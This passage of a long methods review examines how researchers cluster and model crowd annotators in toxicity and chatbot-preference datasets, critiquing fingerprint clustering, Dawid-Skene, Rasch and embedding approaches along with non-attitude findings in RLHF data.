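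A single comment is also weak evidence of a cluster's view. If members of both clusters did an average amount of work, about five of a comment's ten ratings came from Cluster 0 and two or three from Cluster 1. The "most common rating" in the smaller cluster may then be the opinion of two people, or of one careless person if no two members agreed. Among nearly 160,000 comments, some would show a wide gap by chance. Spammers could also explain why an abusive comment received a +1, since Balayn and colleagues found that most spammers in these data kept choosing one positive label.

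Some of the disputed comments also had little to do with manners. Where the clusters' most common ratings were more than three points apart, Cambo found a few comments that alleged an organised effort to control an article. In one, an editor complained that the CIA kept deleting his links. Cambo suggests that annotators who found the conspiracy plausible saw a useful warning, while the others saw a harmful accusation. Words about death and violence appeared both in threats and in discussions of articles about wars and terrorist attacks.

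### What the word counts measure

The statistical tests reuse the labels that formed the clusters. A fingerprint adds up the topics of the comments an annotator called toxic, and the Empath totals add up the words in those comments. Statisticians call it double dipping when researchers use the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the problem, quotes a warning about it from 1949 and cites evidence that it remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

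*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) gives a clear example, in which an algorithm divides observations from one bell-shaped distribution into two clusters that then appear to differ significantly. If the cut falls at the average, the means of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the difference will be highly significant in an ordinary test. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) points out that the test fails because its reference distribution applies to groups fixed before anyone saw the data.

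Given this head start, the differences that Cambo and Gergle found are surprisingly small. A $D$ of 0.188 means that, at any cut-off on the "negative emotion" totals, the shares of the two clusters below it differ by at most about 19 percentage points. If the clusters were equally large, someone guessing an annotator's cluster from this total alone would be right about 59% of the time. The results are statistically significant because the clusters are large: with 1,730 and 900 members, any $D$ above about 0.09 remains significant after correction for 210 tests.

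(The published p-values look odd as well. For two groups of fixed size, a larger $D$ must give a smaller p-value, but "swearing terms" has both a smaller $D$ than "negative emotion" and a smaller p-value. Either the number of annotators varied between tests or the table contains an error. It makes no difference to significance, since by the standard formula even the smallest $D$ in the table would have a p-value below one in a billion.)

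The list of categories raises a bigger doubt about the civility interpretation. The 25 categories with the highest $D$ include "toy", "driving", "reading" and "shape and size", and their values all lie between 0.154 and 0.188. "Shape and size" ranks just above "swearing terms". If the clusters disagreed mainly about swearing, "swearing terms" should have a clearly higher $D$ than "driving".

This pattern would appear if some people just called more text toxic overall. Suppose one annotator rates 60 comments toxic and another rates 40, with no difference in the kind of comment. The first will tend to have higher totals for swearing, toys, driving and everything else, since long comments contain words of many sorts. The same happens if the first annotator is no stricter but labelled more comments. Workload doesn't affect the cosine similarity between fingerprints, but it does affect the Empath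 totals. A fairer measure would compare the share of comments with swear words that each annotator called toxic with the share of all comments that the same annotator called toxic.

Researchers who group patients have met the same problem. *Data-driven subtypes of major depressive disorder* reviewed ten studies that had sorted a total of 3,270 patients into classes by their symptoms. In 62 of the 71 significant differences between classes, the class that was more severely depressed overall also scored higher on the particular symptom. Most of the supposed subtypes were thus more and less severe versions of one illness. This is known as the salsa effect, after a comparison to "mild, medium and hot salsa" quoted in *Data-driven segmentation of type 2 diabetes mellitus patients*. Among annotators, the corresponding trait is severity.

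The clusters may not even differ mainly over toxic comments. Most Wikipedia comments are routine, and the scale gives annotators a choice between "neither" and "healthy" for an ordinary remark about formatting. Imagine two annotators who rate the same 100 comments on one topic. They agree on the ten that are toxic and give them all −1, but one rates the other 90 as 0 and the other rates them as +1. The cosine similarity of their fingerprints is

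$$\frac{10 \times 10}{90^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.01$$

and a clustering algorithm would put them far apart, although a moderator who used their labels would remove exactly the same comments. A split of this kind would explain how two clusters could be fairly distinct in their fingerprints and still have such similar totals of toxic words. Varying workloads also blur the totals, however, so the small values of $D$ don't prove it.

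### The data scientist among the annotators

Cambo also rated 97 comments himself to see how his judgments compared with those of the two clusters. To choose the comments, he sorted the collection by the difference between the clusters' most common ratings and drew up to 13 from each level of disagreement. He shuffled them, answered the same question as the crowd workers, and took notes on how he reached his decisions.

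Cambo found the work harder than he expected. In one comment, an editor discussed research on "free people of color" in colonial Virginia. Cambo knew that scholars of eugenics and phrenology had used academic language to harm people, but he could not tell from a single comment what was going on in this discussion and was not confident he could judge it correctly. He concluded that many of his ratings "did not have an obvious connection to my values" as he would have described them beforehand.

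His fingerprint fell inside Cluster 0, as he had predicted, but close to the border with Cluster 1. This surprised him because he disapproved of the abusive comments that Cluster 1 tended to accept and had expected to be near the middle of Cluster 0. He attributed this position to the complaints that quote someone else's profanity, but his unusual mix of comments could have shifted his fingerprint even if he had judged each comment as a typical member of Cluster 0 would. Nearness to a border on a UMAP map is also hard to interpret, and Cambo and Gergle warn against reading too much into patterns on such maps.

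The notes are more informative than the location. If the person who designed the analysis could not trace his own ratings back to his values, a reader of the fingerprints is unlikely to do so for 2,630 strangers.

### How to test the clusters

A null comparison would show whether the clusters are more distinct than expected by chance. For each comment, a researcher could shuffle the ten ratings among the ten people who gave them. This would preserve each comment's ratings and each annotator's set of comments but remove the effect of personal habits. The researcher would then rebuild the fingerprints, run UMAP and DBSCAN with the original settings, and record the silhouette score both on the map and in the original 65 dimensions. If $k$ of $N$ repetitions score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$, the formula Contreras used.

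If the real clusters beat the shuffled ones, annotators have consistent habits, but the habit could still be severity or a preference for "neither". A second comparison would keep these habits and remove everything else. It would need simulated ratings from a model such as

$$P(y_{ad} \le \ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau_{a\ell} - \theta_d)}}$$

where $y_{ad}$ is annotator $a$'s rating of comment $d$, $\theta_d$ is how healthy the comment appears to people in general, and $\tau_{a\ell}$ is the annotator's personal cut-off between the label $\ell$ and the next one up. The cut-offs let each person be strict or lenient and use the middle of the scale in their own way, but they are the same for every topic. If ratings simulated from this model produce clusters as distinct as the real ones, there is no need to suppose that the annotators disagree about particular kinds of comment.

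The civility interpretation also needs a test on labels that played no part in the clustering. A researcher could split the comments in half, use one half to build the fingerprints and cluster the annotators, and then compare how the same people rated the other half. An average annotator would have about 222 comments in each half. Splitting the annotators instead would not be enough. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, report that false positives remain extremely common even when one dataset defines the groups and an independent one tests them. The researcher still has to assign the new people to groups, using the same measurements that the test then compares.

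Before looking at the second half, independent readers could mark which comments are rude and which would help to improve an article. The competing explanations make different predictions about them:

| Comments in the second half | Clusters differ in severity | Clusters differ in their use of "neither" | Clusters weigh civility against article quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude but helpful | Cluster 0 is harsher | Little difference | Cluster 0 is much harsher |
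| Rude and unhelpful | Cluster 0 is harsher to a similar degree | Little difference | Little difference |
| Polite and routine | Cluster 0 is slightly harsher | One cluster prefers "neither", the other "healthy" | Little difference |

Only the first two rows together can support the civility interpretation, because a large gap for rude but helpful comments is not evidence for it if the gap is equally large for rude and unhelpful ones.

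Cambo and Gergle's paper includes none of these tests. The case study shows that it is possible to compare thousands of annotators who labelled almost no comments in common, and that the clusters differ modestly in how much text they called toxic and what it contained. It does not establish that there are two separate camps, and the conflict between civility and article quality is a hypothesis drawn from reading selected comments. This matters because Cambo and Gergle suggest that developers might give less weight to a mined position, or ignore it, if its members systematically mark African-American English as toxic. A developer who did this without checking for severity could remove the strictest annotators in the dataset while believing they had removed a prejudice.

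## What other methods tell annotators apart by their labels?

Severity may explain much of the difference between the two Wikipedia clusters, and statisticians could estimate it long before annotator fingerprinting existed. Other researchers group annotators by how often they agree with each other, or train a neural network to learn a numerical description of each annotator along with the task. Neither approach models how a person arrives at a label.

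### One true label and a table of errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when nobody knows the correct answers. Their model assumes that every item has one true, unobserved label. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each possible true label, the probability that the annotator chooses each label. With two labels, the matrix has two free numbers: how often the annotator labels a toxic comment as toxic, and how often they label a harmless one as toxic. With the five Wikipedia labels, it has 20.

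Anyone who knew the true labels could fill in the matrices by counting. Anyone who knew the matrices could work out the true labels by giving more weight to reliable annotators. Expectation-maximisation starts from a guess, such as the vote shares, and alternates between the two calculations. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the manual for a software version, sets out both steps. The E-step estimates the probability that item $i$ has the true label $c$:

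$$P(z_i = c) \propto p_c \prod_j e_j(y_{ij} \mid c)$$

Here $p_c$ is how common the label $c$ is, and $e_j(y_{ij} \mid c)$ is the entry in annotator $j$'s matrix for the label $j$ gave. The M-step then recalculates the matrices using these probabilities as fractional counts. The steps repeat until the estimates converge, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

With the five annotators from the first example, this ends up counting the minority's labels as errors. All five agreed about two threats and two thank-you notes, but only Dev and Eli labelled the four swearing comments toxic. Based on the vote shares, each swearing comment starts with a 40% probability of being toxic. The first round of calculation lowers this to 19%, the second to 3% and the third to almost zero. Ana, Ben and Carla end up with perfect matrices. Dev and Eli end up with a false-alarm rate of two thirds, because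 they called four of the six comments now treated as harmless toxic.

Their low standing carries over to other comments. Suppose only Dev and Eli label a ninth comment, and both call it toxic. The model has learned that a quarter of comments are toxic, so it calculates

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{0.25 \times 1^2}{0.25 \times 1^2 + 0.75 \times (2/3)^2} \approx 0.43$$

and the comment goes into the dataset as "not toxic", although the only two people who read it disagreed with that. A majority vote would have kept their label. The matrix also leaves out what the two objected to. Someone who called four of the six harmless comments toxic at random would have the same false-alarm rate.

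Assuming one true label makes sense for a question like whether an X-ray shows a fracture. There the method can even rescue a correct minority, if the people who outvoted it have a poor record on other items. It suits questions of offence less well. Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, tried to predict the full spread of opinion about social media posts in six datasets. A classifier trained on the output of the Dawid-Skene model was always close to the worst and often the worst by far. They suggest that the model mistakes disagreement for poor work, and that most datasets have too few labels per item for it. (It was also at a disadvantage in this contest, since its purpose is to find one label and not a spread.)

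Xu and Jurgens describe two improvements. Partial pooling treats the annotators' matrices as draws from a common distribution, so estimates for people with few labels are pulled towards the average. The NUTMEG model estimates a separate answer for each demographic group. It preserves disagreement between groups but still treats someone who disagrees with their own group as mistaken.

### Severity as a number on a scale

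The many-facet Rasch model, which psychologists use for ratings by several judges, doesn't treat a stricter annotator as an unreliable one. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 annotators. Each annotator answered ten questions about every comment, which together place it on a scale from supportive to genocidal. For each question, the model gives the log-odds of choosing a label over the next milder one:

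$$\log \frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The level of comment $n$ on the hate speech scale is $\theta_n$. The difficulty of question $i$ is $\delta_i$, included because people say yes more readily to some questions, such as whether a comment is disrespectful, than to others, such as whether it calls for genocide. The threshold $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to reach label $k$ from the one below, and $\alpha_j$ is the severity of annotator $j$.

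A high $\alpha_j$ makes harsh labels less likely, because the formula follows the convention of examinations, where a severe marker gives low marks. An annotator who is severe in the sense used so far therefore has a low $\alpha_j$.

If a comment has a level of 1 and the question's difficulty and threshold are both 0, an annotator with an $\alpha$ of 0 has log-odds of 1 and chooses the harsher of two labels 73% of the time. An annotator with an $\alpha$ of 2 has log-odds of −1 and chooses it 27% of the time. The two will often disagree, but in the model their different $\alpha$ values can explain this without either being wrong. Kennedy and colleagues therefore reject agreement as the main test of quality. They want each annotator to be consistent, so that one number describes that person's style of rating.

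They estimate the reliability of the severity scores at 94%, meaning that nearly all of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between annotators rather than estimation error. This is good evidence that annotators differ systematically, although the figure may be somewhat too high. Each score is based on 26 comments with ten answers each, and the model treats these as 260 separate pieces of evidence, but an annotator's overall impression of a comment probably affects all ten answers.

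The method's weakness is that it gives each person a single severity for every kind of comment. Dev objects only to swearing, but the model would score him as somewhat strict about everything and predict that he also judges polite sneers harshly. An annotator who is strict about insults to one group and lenient about insults to another could be scored as average. The model would also fit that person's labels badly. Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics, among other indicators, to remove annotators whose work seemed poor, and a filter like this could also remove people with an unusual but consistent view. A researcher could give each annotator a separate severity for each topic, but that would take many more labels per person.

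### Why annotators need items in common

Suppose one set of annotators calls 30% of its comments toxic, and another set calls 50% of entirely different comments toxic. The second set may be stricter, or its comments may be worse. The Rasch model cannot settle the matter, because anyone can add the same constant $c$ to the level of every comment in the second set and to the $\alpha$ of every annotator who labelled them:

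$$(\theta_n + c) - (\alpha_j + c) = \theta_n - \alpha_j$$

All the predicted probabilities stay the same, so the model fits the labels equally well for any value of $c$. Collecting more labels within each set does not help determine $c$. A researcher could assume that the two sets of comments are equally toxic on average, which is reasonable if a platform assigned comments to the sets at random. Otherwise, at least one annotator has to label comments from both sets.

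Kennedy and colleagues designed their batches of comments to overlap. Six of each annotator's 26 comments came from a reference set. They sorted the other comments into groups of four, each covering the range from supportive to hateful, and assigned each group at random to four different batches. Two batches are linked if they share a group or if both overlap with a third batch.

The links can therefore be indirect, which makes the Rasch model useful where pairs of annotators have labelled few items in common. *Investigating Annotator Bias with a Graph-Based Approach* (Wich, Al Kuwatly and Groh, 2020) examined the Wikipedia data on personal attacks, the companion to the toxicity data. Only 19% of the possible pairs among its 4,053 annotators had labelled a comment in common, but chains of shared comments connected all the annotators. Their severities can be compared, although an estimate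 is less certain when it depends on a long chain or on few shared comments.

### Annotators as a network

Wich and colleagues also used this network to find groups. They linked any two annotators who had labelled the same comment and weighted the link by how well the two agreed. They then ran the Louvain method, an algorithm that looks for communities whose members have stronger links to each other than to everyone else. The method needs only coded labels, not the text of the comments or any information about the annotators.

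The number of communities depends on how one measures agreement. The algorithm found four with a plain percentage and ten with Cohen's kappa, probably because the network had changed. Kappa is undefined when two people used one and the same label for every comment they shared, so Wich and colleagues deleted the line between them. This removed 868,849 of the 1,560,078 lines, all of them between people who had never disagreed. They therefore devised another weight that also takes into account how many comments two people shared. A single shared comment gives a weight of 0.6 if the two annotators agreed and 0.2 if they didn't, and further comments can move it towards 1 or 0.

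With that weight, three of the communities were large enough to study. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, 0.46 and 0.40 within them, compared with 0.46 for all annotators. The researchers also calculated alpha for each pair of communities combined. If two communities had opposite views of what counts as an attack, agreement should be lower in the combined pair than in either community alone, but this did not happen for any of the three pairs. For example, the communities with alphas of 0.49 and 0.46 had a combined alpha of 0.49. The algorithm may have grouped annotators by how consistent they were rather than by opposing views.

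As a second check, the researchers trained a classifier on each community's labels and tested it on the labels of all three. They used the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. Each classifier did best on its own community's labels, as expected if the communities differ, but its lead over the closest rival was at most 0.1 points out of 100. That is too small to show that the communities' labels would produce noticeably different models.

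### The most divided split and the tree

Instead of looking for people who agree, one can look for the division that sets annotators most sharply against each other. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, describe how Akhtar, Basile and Patti did this in 2020. They searched exhaustively for the two groups with the greatest difference in labelling patterns, then trained a classifier for each group and combined the two. For $n$ annotators, the number of possible divisions is

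$$2^{n-1} - 1$$

The five annotators in the example can be split into two groups in 15 ways, and the search would pick Ana, Ben and Carla against Dev and Eli. Twenty annotators can be split in 524,287 ways and fifty in more than 500 trillion, so an exhaustive search is practical only for small teams.

The search returns a most divided split even when the labels are random, so a fair test needs a division fixed in advance. Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, describe a suitable dataset of 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. All six annotators labelled every tweet. Three were Muslim immigrants in the UK and three had a Western background. Six people can be split into two groups in 31 ways, so an algorithm that recovered exactly these two groups from the labels alone would be unlikely to have done so by luck.

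In 2023, Lo and Basile used hierarchical clustering, which does not require choosing the number of groups beforehand. The standard procedure starts with each annotator alone and repeatedly joins the two most similar annotators or groups until everyone is in one group. The joins form a tree, which shows small groups inside larger ones. In the example, Ana, Ben and Carla gave identical labels, and so did Dev and Eli, so each of these groups forms immediately. The two groups join last because they agree on only half of the comments. A researcher still has to decide where to cut the tree to get groups, and random labels also produce a tree.

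### Agreement-based clustering in many languages

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler procedure on 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. They measure how much each pair of annotators agrees on the items both labelled. They use Cohen's kappa where each item has one label, and Jaccard similarity (the share of labels in common) where an item can have several. They put the scores in a similarity matrix and subtract each from 1 to get a distance. Ana and Ben have a kappa of 1, so their distance is 0. Ana and Dev agree on half of the eight comments, and chance alone would give 37.5%, so their kappa is 0.2 and their distance is 0.8.

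The k-means algorithm then sorts the annotators into a fixed number of clusters. Each cluster gets its own label for every item that its members labelled, chosen by a vote among those members, and a model learns to predict the clusters' labels instead of one majority label. Belay and colleagues set the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels that any item has, which is usually three, so the number of perspectives the method finds depends on the labelling budget. If the whole team labelled every item, this rule puts each person in their own cluster. The researchers could therefore compare clustered with individual annotators on only 15 of the 40 datasets.

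One of the 15 contains Nigerian Pidgin texts that eleven people labelled by sentiment. One person labelled 7,982 texts and another only 676, so separate models for each person would have had very different amounts of training data. Grouping the people into clusters of three, three and five reduced this imbalance only partly, since one cluster had labels for 1,266 of about 11,200 training texts, while the others had labels for 9,736 and 8,208.

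The researchers tried three ways of training on the clusters. In all 15 datasets, the best of the three had a higher F1 score than a model trained on majority labels, by between 1.4 and 48.3 points. The three largest gains tell us little, however. In these datasets, the majority-vote model scored almost exactly what it would have scored by giving every text the commonest label:

| Dataset | Commonest label | Score for always choosing it | Majority-vote model | Best clustered model |
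|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin, sentiment | Negative (55%) | 23.7 | 23.5 | 71.8 |
| Mozambican Portuguese, sentiment | Neutral (66%) | 26.5 | 26.5 | 66.3 |
| English, hate speech | Not hateful (91%) | 47.5 | 47.4 | 73.6 |

The majority-vote models seem to have learned nothing useful here, so almost any working model would have beaten them. Models of individual annotators are a better comparison. The best clustered model beat the best individual-annotator model in 13 of the 15 datasets, often by a few points, and needed less computing power.

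This supports clustering as a way to train a classifier, but not as a way to find perspectives, because Belay and colleagues scored every model by how well it reproduced the majority label. A cluster that preserved a minority view would gain nothing on this test. They also did not compare the clusters with other information about the annotators, because the datasets identified annotators only by codes. They leave open how to cluster people who labelled no items in common, which is true of four in five pairs of annotators in the personal-attack data.

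### Descriptions that a model learns

A neural network can learn about annotators without comparing them in pairs. Mokhberian and colleagues give each annotator an embedding, which starts out as random numbers. A language model turns the text $x$ into an embedding $e(x)$ of the same length, and the program adds the two:

$$g(x, a) = e(x) + f(a)$$

where $f(a)$ is the embedding of annotator $a$. A final layer uses the sum to predict the label that this annotator gave this text. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the text model and the annotator's numbers. It also keeps the numbers small, so that a person with few labels doesn't get an extreme embedding. An optional "contrastive" term moves two annotators closer when they gave the same text the same label and apart when they disagreed.

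The researchers tested this on tweets rated for offensiveness, tweets from a study of racial bias, and an irony dataset. They calculated an F1 score for each annotator and averaged the scores, so that people with few labels counted as much as people with many. The version with the contrastive term scored 2.9, 2.5 and 1.1 points higher than a model that predicts the same label for everyone. It also beat a network with a separate output layer for each annotator, which had too little data to learn from when someone had labelled only a few texts.

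To find out what the embeddings had captured, the researchers added 16 artificial annotators to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who never did. The two groups were clearly separated on a UMAP map, and the real annotators were also arranged by how often they agreed with the majority. This shows that the embeddings contain information about labelling, but distance from the majority is a crude description of a person, because strict annotators, lenient annotators and spammers can all be far from it. Mokhberian and colleagues say they have not solved the problem of telling noise from real disagreement.

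The addition in the formula may explain why the description is so crude. If the final layer is a single linear one, as the paper implies, and there are two labels, the log-odds of "offensive" are

$$w \cdot e(x) + w \cdot f(a) + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and constant. The term for the annotator, $w \cdot f(a)$, is the same for every text. It does the same work as severity in the Rasch model, only with the opposite sign. The embedding may have hundreds of numbers, but in predicting labels it can make Dev stricter only about everything, not about swearing in particular.

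A network can learn such particular habits if the annotator's code interacts with the words. Sarumi and colleagues tested a method that adds a special word identifying the annotator to the text before the language model processes it. This predicted individual labels 0.4 to 9 points better than the text alone on all seven of their datasets. The number of labels per annotator mattered most, although on most datasets the benefit of more labels levelled off after a couple of hundred per annotator.

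They also tried something very close to a fingerprint. For each annotator, they averaged the embeddings of all the texts the person had labelled positive, did the same for the negative ones, and joined the two averages. Used alone, this description was clearly better than the text-only model on only one of the seven datasets, possibly because averages over many texts are much the same for everyone. The result suggests that a summary of what someone labelled can miss much of what distinguishes them, though a topic-based fingerprint could still do better.

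### The search for minority voices

In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) used learned representations to look for groups of annotators, including minorities within minorities. Their data were news sentences that 784 people had judged for political bias, and statements about global warming that 398 people had accepted, rejected or judged neutral. They trained several neural networks to predict each person's labels. For every combination of a text and an annotator, they took the list of numbers from the last internal layer, then compressed these lists with UMAP and clustered them with k-means. The networks received no information about the annotators' backgrounds, which the researchers used only to interpret the clusters.

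The clusters, called voices, consist of single judgements, not people. One annotator can contribute to several voices, for example by siding with conservatives on one subject and with liberals on another. This is more realistic than giving each person one position, but it means a voice is not a group of annotators in the sense of position mining.

Vitsakis and colleagues checked the clusters in three ways. Their best model had a silhouette score of 0.53 on the news data, which they consider adequate separation. Without UMAP compression the score was 0.01, so almost all of the separation appears only after compression, as it did for Contreras's khipus.

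Next they compared the clusters with the annotators' politics and education. They call a cluster "prototypical" if any group's share of it differs by at least ten percentage points from that group's share of the whole dataset. Of the 19 clusters in the news data, seven were prototypical for politics and four for education. Some clusters would meet this threshold by chance. If each cluster came from 41 different annotators (784 divided by 19), random sorting would put the share of left-leaning annotators at least ten points off in about one cluster in five, and the shares of the two other political groups could also deviate. Smaller clusters would meet the threshold by chance more often. Another algorithm split the news data into 862 clusters, all of which were prototypical for both politics and education. The researchers set that result aside because nobody could read so many clusters.

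Finally, they read examples from selected clusters. In the global warming data, Republicans made up 21% of annotators but 60% of one cluster, where annotators mostly accepted that the climate is changing but showed no agreement on more political statements. Another cluster was 66% Republican and unusually well educated, and its labels on technical claims were less often neutral. These are plausible minority views, but the researchers chose the clusters for their distinctive membership and knew who was in them when they interpreted the labels. One cluster in the news data contained both answers to the same sentence about transgender athletes, so it is hard to call that cluster a shared opinion.

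The networks may also have identified individual annotators. The input included a unique code for each annotator, and Vitsakis and colleagues found that some versions of their method grouped judgements mainly by that code or by similar sentences. A cluster of one person's judgements is bound to be uniform in politics and education. Showing that a voice belongs to more than a few people would require finding it again among annotators whose judgements were not used in training.

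### Which method suits which data

The choice depends on whether the question has a correct answer, how many items the annotators share and how many labels each person gave.

| Method | Suitable data | What it tells us about annotators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrices (Dawid and Skene) | Questions with a correct answer, and many labels per person | How often each person confuses one label with another | Counts a minority view as error |
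| Many-facet Rasch model | Ordered labels, with chains of shared items connecting all annotators | How strict each person is | Assumes the same strictness for every kind of item |
| Network communities | Large crowds in which many pairs share several items | Who tends to agree with whom | May separate consistent from careless annotators |
| Exhaustive search for a split | A small team that labelled the same items | The two most opposed groups | Finds a split in random labels too |
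| Hierarchical clustering | Enough shared items for every pair | Groups within groups | Someone must decide where to cut the tree |
| Agreement-based k-means | More annotators than labels per item, with overlap between most pairs | A few clusters to train a model on | The number of clusters is fixed in advance |
| Annotator embeddings | Little overlap, but preferably a couple of hundred labels per person | How to predict each person's labels | Hard to interpret, and may mostly reflect distance from the majority |
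| Clusters of single judgements ("voices") | Little overlap, with background information for checking | Opinions that may cut across groups of people | Clusters may reflect individuals or similar texts |
| Topic-based fingerprints | Little overlap, but many labels per person on each topic | Which labels each person gives to which topics | Mixes what people saw with how they judged, unless corrected |

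## Is the pattern a stable trait of the annotator?

The methods described so far can show that two annotators label differently. To call the difference a trait, a researcher also needs evidence that it comes from how the annotators judge and would persist if they labelled other items next month. Other things can make a fingerprint look distinctive, including carelessness, fatigue, an unusual reading of the instructions and, unless corrected for, the mix of items each person received. Some annotators may also have no opinion to express.

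*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor who rates chatbot answers for several AI companies and admits to either choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose. One anonymous contractor's account doesn't show how common this is, but both habits would affect a fingerprint. Someone who labels comments at random gives each label about equally often in every topic. Several such people would have similar fingerprints, and a clustering algorithm could group them as if they shared a view. Someone who always picks the worst answer would have the reverse of a careful annotator's fingerprint, and it would be just as repeatable.

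Fatigue changes an annotator's pattern more gradually. An annotator might read the first hundred comments carefully, then start clicking "healthy" on anything without a swear word. A fingerprint built from all of their labels would average these two ways of working and match neither.

### Answers from people with no opinion

People often answer questions they have no view on. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question again months later.

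Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators score or compare a chatbot's answers and developers train the chatbot to produce answers people prefer. They distinguish four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. In each example, one annotator scored the same answer more than once.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example |
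|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the form requires an answer | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or a failure to read | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
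| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may be loosely formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

To find such cases, the researchers looked for pairs of near-identical prompts where the same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 among 683 pairs, or 20%. But in 70 of the 136, the chatbot had given different answers, which may deserve different scores. In an appendix, the researchers report 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold and a rate of 55%, so it is hard to say how common inconsistency is in PRISM.

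Only 44 cases remained when the researchers required the same prompt, answer and model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, largely because the researchers defined that category as cases where they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score to another. Context could be such a reason, since "How can I help you today?" suits the start of a conversation better than the middle. The researchers acknowledge that they examined only inconsistent scores, so they cannot estimate how many consistent ones were also non-attitudes.

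In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent except in wording. In 71% of 281 comparisons, an annotator rated the two versions within 15 points of each other, but in 17% the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

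The reactor example may not be a fair test. The average rating fell from 80 to 65 between the two versions, so annotators may have noticed a difference in meaning that the researchers did not. A pair of prompts about reverse-engineering software is better evidence of instability. Their average ratings were almost identical, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart.

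This kind of instability affects a fingerprint less than it affects a single label, because a fingerprint combines many labels and random swings partly cancel out. It matters most when an annotator has labelled only a few items on a topic.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. This would make the choice of annotators decisive for almost one prompt in five. However, "inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$:

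$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as in general. A ratio near 0 means the person gives almost everything in the theme the same rating.

A low ratio does not show that an annotator's ratings are stable over time. Suppose five prompts concern self-harm, and two of them come from people who want to prevent it. An annotator who rates all five at 90 has a ratio of 0. Another rates the two preventive prompts at 10 and the other three at 90, which gives a variance of 1,536. If her ratings vary about that much elsewhere, her ratio is about 1, even if she would give the same ratings next month. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between prompts can therefore look less consistent than one who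 rates them all as harmful. This may partly explain why annotators with low ratios gave higher harm ratings.

The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the average by only half as much, about 6.6 points. The researchers also repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Drawing all five from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, or say how many verdicts would change after removing a random half of the annotators. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects verdicts, but it is weak evidence that the excluded people had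 no real opinions.

The ratio also varies more between themes than between annotators. In the researchers' statistical model, demographic, political and psychological measures explained almost none of its variation. Of the variance that remained, about 51% was between themes and 11% between annotators.

### A consistent answer to a different question

An annotator can be perfectly consistent while interpreting the task differently from everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If these three compared chatbot answers to someone with a frightening diagnosis, they could agree on which answer has the most facts, which is kindest and which has the most practical advice, but still choose different winners every time. Their fingerprints would differ, and would still differ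 if they labelled the same items again.

Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance. A question is invariant if people who have the same view of the thing it is meant to measure are equally likely to give each answer, whatever group they belong to:

$$P(Y = y \mid \theta, g) = P(Y = y \mid \theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $\theta$ is the person's view and $g$ is the group. In the example, the equation fails because the answer also depends on how people understand the word.

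If annotators value different things, training a model that adapts to different users may make sense. If they only interpret "helpful" differently, the developer could instead ask separately whether each answer is accurate, complete and clearly written, or interview annotators about what they thought the question meant. A statistical alternative is to match people from different groups who give similar ratings overall, then look for items that the groups still rate differently. Annotators may also interpret the Wikipedia toxicity scale differently, because it mixes politeness with helpfulness.

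### Working conditions

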